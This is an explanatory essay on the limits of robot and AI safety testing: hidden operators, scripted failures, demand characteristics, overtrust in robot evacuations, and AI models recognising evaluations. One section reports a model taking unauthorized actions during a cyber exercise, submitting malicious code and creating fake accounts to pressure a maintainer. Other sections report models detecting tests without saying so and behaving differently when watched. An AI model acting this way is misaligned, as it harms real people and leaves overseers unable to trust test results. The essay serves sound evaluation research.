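*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study a robotic version of a crash cart, the hospital trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment. A facilitator named an item, such as gloves, and the participant asked the cart for it. The wizard heard the request and selected the drawer or item on a screen. The cart then announced the drawer and lit the LEDs beside it, and the wizard switched them off once the participant had the item. The wizard worked right beside or behind the cart, but the team presented this person as a supervisor checking the system's logs.

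The cart therefore understood speech as well as a person would, because a person standing next to the participant was interpreting it. It could reply only with preset phrases, typed text and lights. The delay before each reply depended on how quickly the wizard could find the item, so for the hospital sessions, which involved more supplies, the team built a screen that linked each item to its drawer. If the wizard had clicked on the wrong item, the participant would have seen the robot make a mistake that its future software might never make.

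### What a wizard study can show

A wizard lets researchers test a design before they spend years building it, and control how well the robot behaves. *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) describes an experiment with more than 60 people on whether a robot's physical presence makes people more willing to follow odd instructions, such as throwing expensive textbooks in the trash. Some participants met the robot in person, and others saw it on live video. Using a wizard let the researchers separate the effect of the robot's presence from the effect of its mistakes, since a robot running by itself might have misheard people more often in one condition. People were more willing to obey the robot when it was in the room.

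The wizard does not undermine that finding, because it is about people. A wizard study of the assistant robot could likewise show that residents step back when the robot announces that it is about to turn, but not that the robot will make the announcement at the right time.

Wizards can also protect participants. Pettersson and Wik cite researchers who simulated a children's game controlled by body movements. The researchers argued that a wizard was kinder to the children than a working prototype, because the wizard could understand movements that software would have misread. This is a good reason to use a wizard in early sessions with frail residents, but the team will not see how the residents cope when software misreads them.

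Pettersson and Wik insist that a wizard, the hidden human operator, must not outperform the intended system. In one study they describe, teachers acted as wizards for language-training software, and one began chatting with a participant in a way that was far too human. Some months into the project, the team stopped the wizard from seeing or hearing the test room, so the wizard received only the participant's mouse movements, as a computer program would.

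### What researchers control and report

Few researchers seem to have taken this precaution. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments from the field's main publications between 2001 and 2011. In 90.7% of them, researchers constrained what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% constrained what the wizard could recognize. Most of these robots therefore had a limited set of phrases and movements, with human eyes and ears behind them. Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's errors, which is 2 out of 54, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. (Some teams may have trained their wizards without mentioning it.)

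Riek proposed a list of questions that such papers should answer:

| Part of the study | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Robot | How many robots and of what kind; which parts ran by themselves and which the wizard controlled |
| User | How many people took part and how the team found them; what instructions they received; what they expected of the robot; whether the simulation convinced them |
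| Wizard | Who the wizard was; whether they knew the hypothesis; how much training they had; how the team controlled what they could recognize and do, and their errors |
| General | Where the study took place; which scenarios and fixed conditions it used; whether it was part of a repeated design process; the limits of the method |

Some newer papers include answers to these questions that can be useful to a care-home manager. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people turn down gifts from robots, the only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses. When the wizard made a mistake, the researchers either did not record that participant's data or added a comment to it. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) reports that the team repeated one trial because the robot malfunctioned. Both ways of handling errors are reasonable in research on people's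 reactions and preferences, but a safety study would need to keep those trials.

Hidden operators are probably less common than they were. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) reviewed 70 studies, published between 2019 and mid-2023, of robots that help people through social interaction. The robot was fully autonomous in 68.6% of the studies, a person handled some of its sensing or actions in 17.1%, and a person handled all of them in 14.3%. The search terms favored autonomous robots, so the true share of human control is likely higher. Users operated the robot themselves in 8 of the 22 studies with human control, often as part of a lesson or therapy. A researcher or professional operated it in the other 14, and users knew this in only 2 of those.

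A person handled the robot's speech recognition in 8 of the 37 studies in real settings (21.6%) and in 2 of the 23 in laboratories (8.7%). These numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because speech recognition works better in a quiet room, so researchers who take a robot somewhere noisy are more likely to need a person to do it. A robot that "worked in a real care home" may therefore still have relied on a person to recognize what people said.

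### Mistakes that never reach the participant

Suppose that in the study of 24 students, each student gave the assistant robot 20 commands, and a wizard listened and understood all of them. The finished product will use an automatic recognizer that misses 5% of commands. If misses are independent, the recognizer would catch all 20 commands in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of sessions and miss at least one in the other 64%. It would miss about 24 of the 480 commands in total, and the study's records would contain none of these misses.

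Most misses are harmless, since the person repeats the command. But suppose residents and staff give the robot 200 commands over a ten-hour day. At a 5% miss rate, it misses one an hour. If only one miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, perhaps because the command was "stop", the robot injures someone every 1,000 hours from this cause alone, a hundred times more often than the care-home claim allows.

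The misses probably won't be independent either. A 5% average could consist of a 2% rate for nine users in ten and a 32% rate for the tenth, who speaks quietly. Only about 40% of sessions would then contain a miss, which looks better than 64%, but the quiet user would have about six misses per session. With a wizard, the quiet user's session would look like everyone else's.

Hidden operators prevent errors of judgment as well as errors of hearing. Suppose a resident points at a chair and tells the robot to put a cup there while her neighbor is about to sit down. The operator will wait without thinking about it. The log will show that the cup was placed a few seconds later than usual, and the team may never find out that the robot needed to notice the neighbor.

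The team could recover part of this information with little extra work by running the real recognizer in the background while the wizard stays in control. If the recognizer missed 24 of the 480 commands, the team would know that its miss rate with these students was roughly 3% to 7%. The team still wouldn't know how people react to a miss, for example whether they raise their voices or lean across the moving arm to take the cup themselves. To find out, the team has to let the misses affect what the arm does, either by putting the recognizer in control or by giving the wizard only the recognizer's output.

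### How the wizard's equipment changes the conversation

*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three ways of controlling the same talking robot head and found that restricting the wizard has side effects. Each of five wizards talked with each of five users about ethical dilemmas, once per interface, for a total of 75 five-minute conversations. One interface gave the wizard video, an automatic transcript and buttons for preset replies. A second added live sound to these. The third was a virtual-reality headset that let the wizard speak freely and copied the wizard's facial expressions onto the robot.

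| Measure | Transcript, preset replies | Live sound, preset replies | Headset, wizard's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot replied | 6.70 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 2.27 seconds |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted the user | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Time the user spent talking | 93 seconds | 106 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Users' rating of perceived safety (out of 5) | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.88 |

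The transcript interface was the closest of the three to what a machine with ordinary speech recognition would receive, but it made the robot slow and rude. Some wizards felt rude themselves when they interrupted people they couldn't hear. Some of the delay came from the wizard having to read a transcript and choose a button, which software could do much faster. Restricting a wizard can therefore make the robot's input more realistic but its responses slower than the product's would be.

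The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who relies on perceived safety, because users rated the robot as safer when the wizard wore the headset, although the robot head was the same and no less able to hurt anyone. The headset changed the voice, gaze and timing at once, so it is hard to say which of these raised the ratings. Forty-two percent of users also suspected that a person was behind that version. There were only five wizards, each with an hour of practice, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

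Miniota and colleagues argue for more studies with this kind of headset, because the conversations are more natural and better reflect future robots. This is a sensible way to study conversation, but it has a drawback for safety claims because it gives the robot even more human ability that the product may not have.

People also behave differently toward a robot when a hidden operator controls it. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of people talking to ERICA, a humanlike robot controlled by either a hidden operator or its own software. In sessions where the robot's job was to listen attentively (109 with an operator and 100 without), people spoke about 9% faster with the operator and laughed in 4.0% of their stretches of speech, compared with 2.4% with the software. In practice job interviews, they used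 fillers such as "um" in 30% of stretches with the operator and 46% with the software. A statistical model given one stretch of speech from the interviews correctly identified which version the person was talking to 69% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple baseline.

These differences matter for the recognizer running in the background, because it would be processing speech from people who talk as they do to a wizard. The evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest, because Elmers and colleagues treated thousands of stretches of speech as independent, although many came from the same people. They also collected the recordings over several years, during which other things changed.

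Wizards differ from one another and from hour to hour, too. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, analyzed three such studies and found that wizards' behavior can vary significantly, which may affect what participants experience. Pettersson and Wik mention wizards who developed different styles despite having the same training and protocols, and an expert who could manage only about three sessions a day because the work was so demanding. If the same tired wizard runs every afternoon session, and the slower version of the robot is always tested → replaced

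### Language models as wizards

A language model could take over the wizard's job, and *On LLM Wizards* (2024) examines how language models behave in that role. A model doesn't get tired, and a team can log all its inputs and outputs. Miniota and colleagues cite a more cautious proposal to treat language models as "Scarecrows", quick and capable stand-ins that researchers should use carefully and openly.

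Whether this helps a safety claim depends mostly on what the company will sell. If the product uses the same model, with the same instructions and the same microphone, the study has no wizard and tests the real system. If the product uses a smaller or cheaper model, the stand-in may still understand requests that the product won't. Even then, a language model that works from the recognizer's transcript has an advantage over a human wizard because it can't hear what the recognizer missed, although it may guess the missing word from context.

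### Scripted people and scripted failures

Researchers often script the people around the robot as well. A confederate is a member of the research team who plays a participant or bystander. In a test of the assistant robot, a confederate dressed as a visitor might cross its path whenever it reaches a mark on the floor. Every participant then sees the same event, which makes comparisons fair, and nobody gets hurt because the confederate knows when to step back.

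If the robot stops for the confederate 50 times out of 50, the zero-event calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% on its failure rate for that crossing, at that speed and from that side. The limit does not apply to a real visitor who stops halfway and turns back. The script fixes when the event happens, what form it takes and how bad it can get, but none of these is fixed in a care home.

Scripted robot failures have the same limits. The crash-cart study planned one successful trial and four failures for each of its 41 participants, in random order. In the failures, the cart told participants to open "the drawer" without specifying which, paused for three seconds before answering, sent them to the wrong drawer, or said that it hadn't understood. Batra and colleagues based these failures on three years of observing such carts in emergency medicine.

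The failure rate was artificially high, however. A hospital would soon stop using a cart that failed four times out of five, and the frequent failures probably affected how people reacted. The most common emotions after a successful trial were surprise (31%) and relief (25%). Nurses who had used a reliable cart for a month would hardly be surprised when it found the gloves, and they might be much slower to question it when it named the wrong drawer.

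The three-second pause is a good example of fixed severity. The team chose it to disrupt the interaction without making people give up, though the crash-cart wizard's reaction time would have added to it. In the study by Miniota and colleagues, the robot's gap with the transcript interface averaged 6.7 seconds, more than twice the scripted three seconds, and nobody had scripted it as a failure. A real network fault could last a minute, and a study of short pauses can't show when a nurse would stop waiting and search the drawers herself.

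The consequences were mild too. Twelve participants were healthcare workers, who used a cart with medical supplies in a hospital training area. The other 29 looked for things like pencils and batteries in a laboratory. Being sent to the wrong drawer for a battery is annoying, but in a real emergency the same mistake could delay a drug. The dataset is useful for helping robots detect errors and recover from them, as Batra and colleagues intended, but it would be poor evidence that staff can safely work around the cart's failures.

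Events can vary even when they are scripted. In 25 of the 214 recorded trials, more than one condition occurred, for example when one failure followed another, and the team excluded these trials from its comparisons between conditions. This was right for the comparisons, but failures in deployment will also come in clusters, and people may cope much worse with two in a row than with one.

Researchers who play a part can give themselves away as well. In pilot tests described in *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (Shrestha, Fermuller and colleagues, 2023), participants connected the sound of keys and mouse clicks with the robot's movements. Playing random clicks to cover the real ones did not solve the problem. The team then built a nearly silent rubber remote control that fitted in a pocket. The researchers used it to operate the robot while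 they walked around, looked busy or stared at their phones, and no participant suspected them.

The deception worked, but it also put a relaxed person in the room with the robot. Participants who see a researcher looking at a phone may reasonably conclude that nothing dangerous is about to happen, and some researchers will act this part more convincingly than others. A team can check for such effects by filming the researchers who play the part, measuring how far they depart from the script and comparing results across confederates. It can also vary the script by drawing speeds, pauses and directions at random from recordings of real visitors.

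### When researchers simulate the person

Steinfeld and colleagues also describe the reverse of a Wizard of Oz study, which they call "Oz of Wizard". The robot's technology is real, and researchers simulate the human. Suppose an engineer wants to know how reliably a robot hand can shake hands with people. Thousands of handshakes with volunteers of every size would be impractical, and an early version of the hand might break someone's fingers. A simplified model of human hands lets the engineer run the test anyway. (Language models that play the user are a newer version of the same idea.)

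They accept a simplified model of the human if tests with people are very risky or impractical, and if precise models of the relevant human behavior are unavailable or hard to get. They also accept simplified models in early rounds of development, but recommend publishing such results only to show that a design deserves a better model or a test with people. Researchers must also state their study's assumptions and explain how the technology could get from there to real use.

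These conditions are sensible for deciding whether a study is worth doing, but they don't make its result accurate. The second condition even means that nobody has a good model to check the result against. Steinfeld and colleagues argue that assuming people follow a simplified model is no riskier than assuming, as a Wizard of Oz study does, that researchers can predict future technology. That is a fair defense of the method as research, but a safety claim can't rest on either assumption without further evidence.

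The two methods can still be useful together. By swinging the assistant robot's arm into a padded dummy a thousand times, the team learns how hard it hits and how often its sensors fail to stop it, both of which a wizard would have hidden. Wizard sessions with residents can show where they stand and when they reach for the cup, which tests with a dummy can't. But neither method shows how residents react to the robot's own mistakes, or how the robot responds to those reactions. To learn that, Steinfeld and colleagues prefer to test the real robot with real people where they will use it.

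They also mention a home assistant robot that came closer to this. Its developers demonstrated it around people at events including a laboratory open house. Running by itself, it failed in roughly 20 of 220 attempts to move a mug to the dishwasher. The developers measured only the robot's performance, so their figures don't show what the people nearby did when it failed.

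## People and AI systems that know they are being tested

Testing the real robot with real people removes the hidden operator, but those people usually still know they are in a study. They have read a consent form, and they can see an experimenter with a stop button. Both can change how they behave around the robot.

### The good subject

People will do a lot for an experimenter. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, reports that casual acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favor typically replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment replied "Where?" to the same request. In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and were told to keep working until the experimenter returned. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a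 half hours. People continued for several hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They explained afterwards that they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but Orne's explanation of the results is plausible. Volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and behave in a way that supports it, often without realizing. Demand characteristics are the cues from which participants infer what the researchers expect, and which therefore change how they behave. These cues can come from the recruitment email, the room, the experimenter's manner or the procedure.

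Suppose the email to the 24 students says that the team hopes to show people can work safely with robots. A helpful student will speak clearly, follow the instructions and keep away from the arm, so the students look more obedient and careful than they would be at home. They probably also believe that a university wouldn't let a robot hurt them, so a student might reach under a moving arm that they would avoid in a warehouse, and look more trusting as a result. Extra care makes the robot seem safer than it is, but extra trust can make it seem more dangerous, so the team can't assume that its results are too optimistic. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because people who notice what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

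Safety precautions can be cues too. Orne describes an experiment in which participants in two groups spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation. The experimenters told the other group that it was a control group and gave it no button. Nobody was deprived of sensation, but the group with the button shifted toward the effects attributed to sensory deprivation on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of these differences were significant, at a lenient threshold of 10%. The stop button in the robot study might make students nervous in the same way, or it might reassure them.

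To find out, the team could describe the procedure to other students without running it, then ask them what the study is about and how they would behave. If their answers match what the real participants did, demand characteristics could explain the behavior. Orne recommends this partly because interviews with the real participants are unreliable. A participant who admits to guessing the purpose may spoil the data, so neither the participant nor the experimenter has much reason to bring it up.

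### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known example in human-robot interaction is a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, wanted to know whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the team recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and did not tell them the true purpose. Participants expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it. The team did tell them that it was also testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

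A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly. It could lead them into the wrong room and drive in a circle twice before reaching the conference room. Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. A participant who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through was nearby and had exit signs.

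All 26 participants followed the robot. By the zero-event calculation used for injuries, this result would be unlikely if fewer than about 89% of such people followed it, so the small sample is not the main problem here.

The team then tried other kinds of failure with the remaining volunteers. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some went toward the room although furniture blocked it.

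### Trust in the robot or trust in the experimenters

Robinette and colleagues describe participants' willingness to follow the robot as overtrust. Georgia Tech suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure for people under time pressure. When asked why they followed it, several participants mentioned its sign, which lit up during the evacuation.

According to The Christian Science Monitor, the paper also suggests other explanations, such as that participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. People who would do push-ups because an experimenter asked them to would probably also walk to the back of a building. On this reading, the participants trusted the university, and the robot only gave them the study's instructions.

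Knowing about the study can't fully explain people's compliance, because people in online experiments know too, and they comply less. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which a robot led people all the way to an exit. With no crowd running the other way, 75% followed a robot that had made no mistakes, and 60% followed one that had. But these participants had no experimenter down the hall and no smoke in front of them, so comparing them with people in the staged fire doesn't show whether the fire added real urgency or more pressure to cooperate.

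In a later study by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, 112 people heard a smoke alarm they weren't expecting, and about 95% of them followed the robot. This makes the original result much more solid, but it doesn't support one explanation over the other, because these people had also come to take part in an experiment with a robot.

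In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality study to control for perceived obligation. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere, lets them explore, and asks them to lead the way out through any exit they like. Anyone who later follows it toward danger is unlikely to think that the rules require it. This is a good control, but it doesn't remove the belief that nobody will be hurt. Participants even learn during the consent process that the program might include life-threatening emergencies.

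The most useful evidence comes from people who didn't know they were being studied. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, put a remotely operated robot outside locked student dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers. Of the people who were alone, 3 of 16 (19%) helped it, compared with 10 of 14 groups (71%). When the robot carried cookies and the name of a fictional delivery company, 16 of 21 individuals (76%) let it in. Of the 15 individuals and groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 helped it anyway, though some may have thought of this only when the researchers interviewed them.

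People can therefore trust robots too much even when no experimenter has asked them to do anything. But the rate ranged from 19% to 76% depending on the robot's appearance, and holding a door is very different from choosing an exit in a fire. Both explanations for the evacuation result are probably partly right. The result is strong evidence that people may follow a robot even after it makes a mistake, but weak evidence that everyone would follow one in a real fire.

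A care home should take the finding seriously whether participants trusted the robot or the experimenters, because residents may similarly trust the home not to keep a dangerous robot. However, a manufacturer could present the same finding as good news. Wagner treats the share of people who follow an evacuation robot as a measure of its usefulness as well as of their trust. If a robot guides people correctly and all 26 participants follow it, the company may advertise 100% compliance, even though some of them were complying with the university rather than the robot.

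### A virtual fire and a staged one

If people behave the same way in virtual reality as in a real building, researchers can study evacuations much more cheaply. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that tested whether they do by recreating an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a closer one they knew.

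The two versions produced closely matching results for which exit people chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot. Data from virtual reality also produced accurate models of how people moved in the physical building. This is encouraging, especially as Wagner reports mixed results from earlier attempts to confirm simulation studies with physical ones. A team comparing ten designs of evacuation robot could reasonably test them all in virtual reality and build only the best two.

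The study concludes that virtual reality has ecological validity for this kind of research, which goes too far if it includes real emergencies, because both fires were staged. In terms of List's sum, the comparison shows that the artificial environment makes little difference, but it can't show the effect of being studied, because participants knew they were being studied in both experiments. If people follow the robot because they think they are supposed to, they will do so in both settings, and the results will agree for that reason.

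Researchers can't easily include a real fire in the comparison. Wagner explains that fight-or-flight responses, which strongly affect how people make decisions, occur only if people believe they may be in danger. A simulated emergency could cause a panic if participants believe it, but the data are doubtful if they don't. Researchers also have to finish within a few days because word of the experiment spreads quickly around a university.

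### When the model suspects a test

In tests of chatbots and of robots that use language models, both the person and the system may react to being tested. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in what a model writes and in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

Recent figures for evaluation awareness range from about 2% to 96%, mostly because researchers count different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives two figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An online summary, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure based on internal activations. There are two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation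 awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports one from Anthropic's system card, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the other.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations that the model correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with internal signs that it considered it might be in a test | About 29% |
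| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a choice the model made | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

Comparing models on the same measure is more reliable. On the measure where Mythos 5.2 scored 43%, earlier models scored 32% (Opus 5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 36% (Opus 5.5), so awareness of being tested seems to be increasing.

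A model's output is a poor guide to its internal state. In the summary of the Mythos Preview card, 6.5% of turns showed clear internal signs of awareness of being tested that the model did not mention, only 0.3% showed both internal signs and a statement, and another 0.8% mentioned a test without clear internal signs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports that internal signs and stated awareness are not necessarily correlated. Searching transcripts for phrases like "this looks like a test" will therefore miss most cases.

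None of these figures measures how much awareness changes behavior. The 43% comes closest, because a transcript counts only if the judge connects the awareness to a concrete choice, but the judge can't observe what the model would have done without that awareness. cheema fairly criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction, since a reader needs both to correct a safety result.

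Believing that it is being tested could make an AI system behave better or worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, giving invalid reasons for thinking so. Believing it was being tested may have made the model behave worse. But it frequently attacked even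 in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so that belief can't fully explain its behavior.

A model might also misbehave to please researchers. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that models sometimes produce the striking behavior safety researchers seem to be looking for, which would make them "good subjects" in Orne's sense. When they trained models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, the models became more sensitive to cues that they were being tested. This result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't distinguish sycophancy from strategic deception inside a model.

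### Why the unaware rate disappears

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model is aware of the test. The failure rate that the team observes is then:

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose the assistant robot's language model gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of conversations when it is aware that it is being tested and 2% when it isn't. If it is aware in 90% of test conversations, the measured rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. In a care home where the model never suspects a test, the rate would be 2%, about seven times as high.

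The team can't determine this from the observed rate alone. They would also see 0.29% if awareness had no effect and both rates were 0.29%. When a is 0.9, the rate when unaware could be anything from zero to 2.9%. To narrow that range, the team has to identify the runs in which the model was unaware and analyze them separately, and there may be very few of them.

| Share of runs with awareness (a) | Observed failure rate | Unaware runs per 1,000 | Total runs needed for 3,000 unaware runs |
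|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.05% | 500 | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.29% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.12% | 10 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0 | Impossible |

By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure, all with the model unaware that it is being tested, would show that its failure rate when unaware is below about 0.1%. As a, the share of runs in which the model knows it is being tested, approaches 1, the test provides less evidence about this rate, and at 1 it provides none. The observed failure rate falls as a rises, so the model looks safer as the test becomes less informative.

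Sorting runs by whether the model mentions being tested hardly helps. Suppose the model is aware of the test in 900 of 1,000 runs but mentions it in only 20. If the team removes those 20, 880 of the remaining 980 runs are still aware runs, and the expected failure rate across the 980 is still 0.29%.

Even if researchers could perfectly sort runs by whether the model was aware of being tested, a difference between the two groups might not be caused by awareness. A far-fetched scenario may make the model suspicious and also make mistakes more likely, so the difference could come from the scenarios. To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to keep the scenario the same and change only whether the model is aware of the test.

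The simplest way to try to keep a model from suspecting a test is to tell it that it is deployed. But when Baek and colleagues did this and then asked models whether they were in an evaluation, the models still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time. The question may have prompted some of these answers, since few real users ask it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker when it suspects a test. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Saying that the scenario is not an evaluation therefore looks more useful, although a model could still suspect a test without printing the marker.

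Researchers can also alter the activations directly, which is called steering. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes a test that inhibits the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. A change in behavior under steering is better evidence of cause and effect than a judge's reading of a transcript. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that strong steering can make a model worse in general. If a steered model gives bad medical advice more often, it may have stopped suspecting a test or become less competent.

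Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed the July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test is the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the equation, better training lowers the failure rates, while greater awareness raises *a*. Either can improve the observed rate by the same amount, but only better training would make the models safer for users.

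### Making tests more like ordinary use

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, so that they are harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and realistic responses from software tools, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Baek and colleagues found that text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Students who try to be helpful may also reveal a test by asking the robot unusually clear and complete questions.

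Realism is hard to maintain because each new model may notice cues that its predecessor missed. In Baek and colleagues' comparison, versions of models that reason at length before answering were 9 to 31 percentage points more likely to identify an evaluation. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's exercise affected real people because it gave the model real internet access, which AISI no longer does as standard. A sealed simulation protects bystanders but gives the model more cues that it is being tested.

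Researchers can instead draw tests from real conversations. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It is based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. For the assistant robot, the team could record questions from residents who consent and use them to test each new version of the model. A resident's question such as "Did I have the white one already?" is a much better test than a researcher's paragraph about medication errors.

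Recorded questions still have gaps. They come from people who used an earlier version of the model, and residents may ask a better one for riskier things. Dangerous conversations are also rare. If one kind occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. The team can add invented examples, but the model may suspect that those are tests.

The team can also compare test results with usage data, which doesn't require knowing what the model suspects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as running fixed tests. If the robot's model gives dangerous advice in 0.29% of test conversations and 2% of similar conversations in care homes, the test has understated the risk, whether or not awareness of being tested is the cause.

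But ordinary use has no answer key, so someone has to recognize the bad advice. If nurses reviewing the conversations catch only one dangerous answer in seven, the care homes will also appear to have a rate of about 0.29%, and the test will look accurate. The mix of questions also has to match, because residents who mostly ask about the weather will bring the average down. Use by a developer's own employees is an even weaker guide to use by residents with dementia. Usage data exist only once people use the system, so the first data on a new version have to come from a small, supervised release.

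## Novelty, habituation and changes to the system

Even data from a supervised release can be misleading if they cover only the first few weeks. People treat a new robot differently from one they have lived with for a year, and by then the manufacturer has probably changed its software.

### What novelty means

The novelty effect is a change in people's behavior that occurs because a system is new to them. The change may fade or reverse with use. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a study of a robot barista, describes the effect as initial excitement that fades, but newness can also make people wary. In the assistant robot's first week, one resident might follow it down the corridor while another stays in her room until it has gone.

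Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, argues that researchers have never properly defined novelty. Some treat it as surprise, others as unfamiliarity, and three neuroscience papers together name six kinds of novelty without defining any of them consistently. Human-robot interaction researchers have mostly regarded novelty as noise, and some early advice was to let participants play with the robot for a while before collecting data. Smedegaard thinks this approach throws away information, because social robots don't fit people's usual categories of living and non-living things, and how people make sense of them now may shape how they treat them later.

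For safety claims, there is a more practical reason to keep the early data: a care home regularly gets new residents and staff. If people are most likely to walk into the arm in their first few days, those injuries matter as much as later ones, though it would be a mistake to assume that the first week represents the rest of the year.

Several other processes also change behavior over time, and researchers can easily mistake them for novelty wearing off.

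| Process | What changes with use | Example | How a first session misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Excitement or wariness fades | A resident who kept her distance comes closer | Too safe if newness made people careful, too dangerous if it made them reckless |
| Learning | People find out how the system behaves | Staff learn which way the arm swings | Usually too dangerous |
| Habituation | People respond less to a repeated signal | Nobody looks up at the warning tone | Too safe |
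| Attachment | People come to care about the system or depend on it | A resident is distressed when the robot goes for repair | Too safe |
| Complacency | People check less because the system is usually right | A nurse stops checking the robot's deliveries | Too safe |

Complacency can increase harm even if the robot improves. Suppose the robot delivers the wrong medicine 1% of the time. At first, a nurse checks 95% of deliveries and catches every error in them, so 0.05% of deliveries are uncaught errors that could harm someone. After six months she checks only 60%, and the rate of uncaught errors is eight times as high, at 0.4%. If the manufacturer has halved the robot's error rate in the meantime, the rate of uncaught errors is still 0.2%, four times the original rate.

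### When the first session points the wrong way

Learning and complacency can together make the trend within one session the opposite of the long-term trend. In this invented example, an error is any time someone puts a hand in the path of the moving arm.

| Time since first use | Errors from inexperience | Errors from inattention | Total per 100 handovers | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | 8 | 0 | 8 | ████████ |
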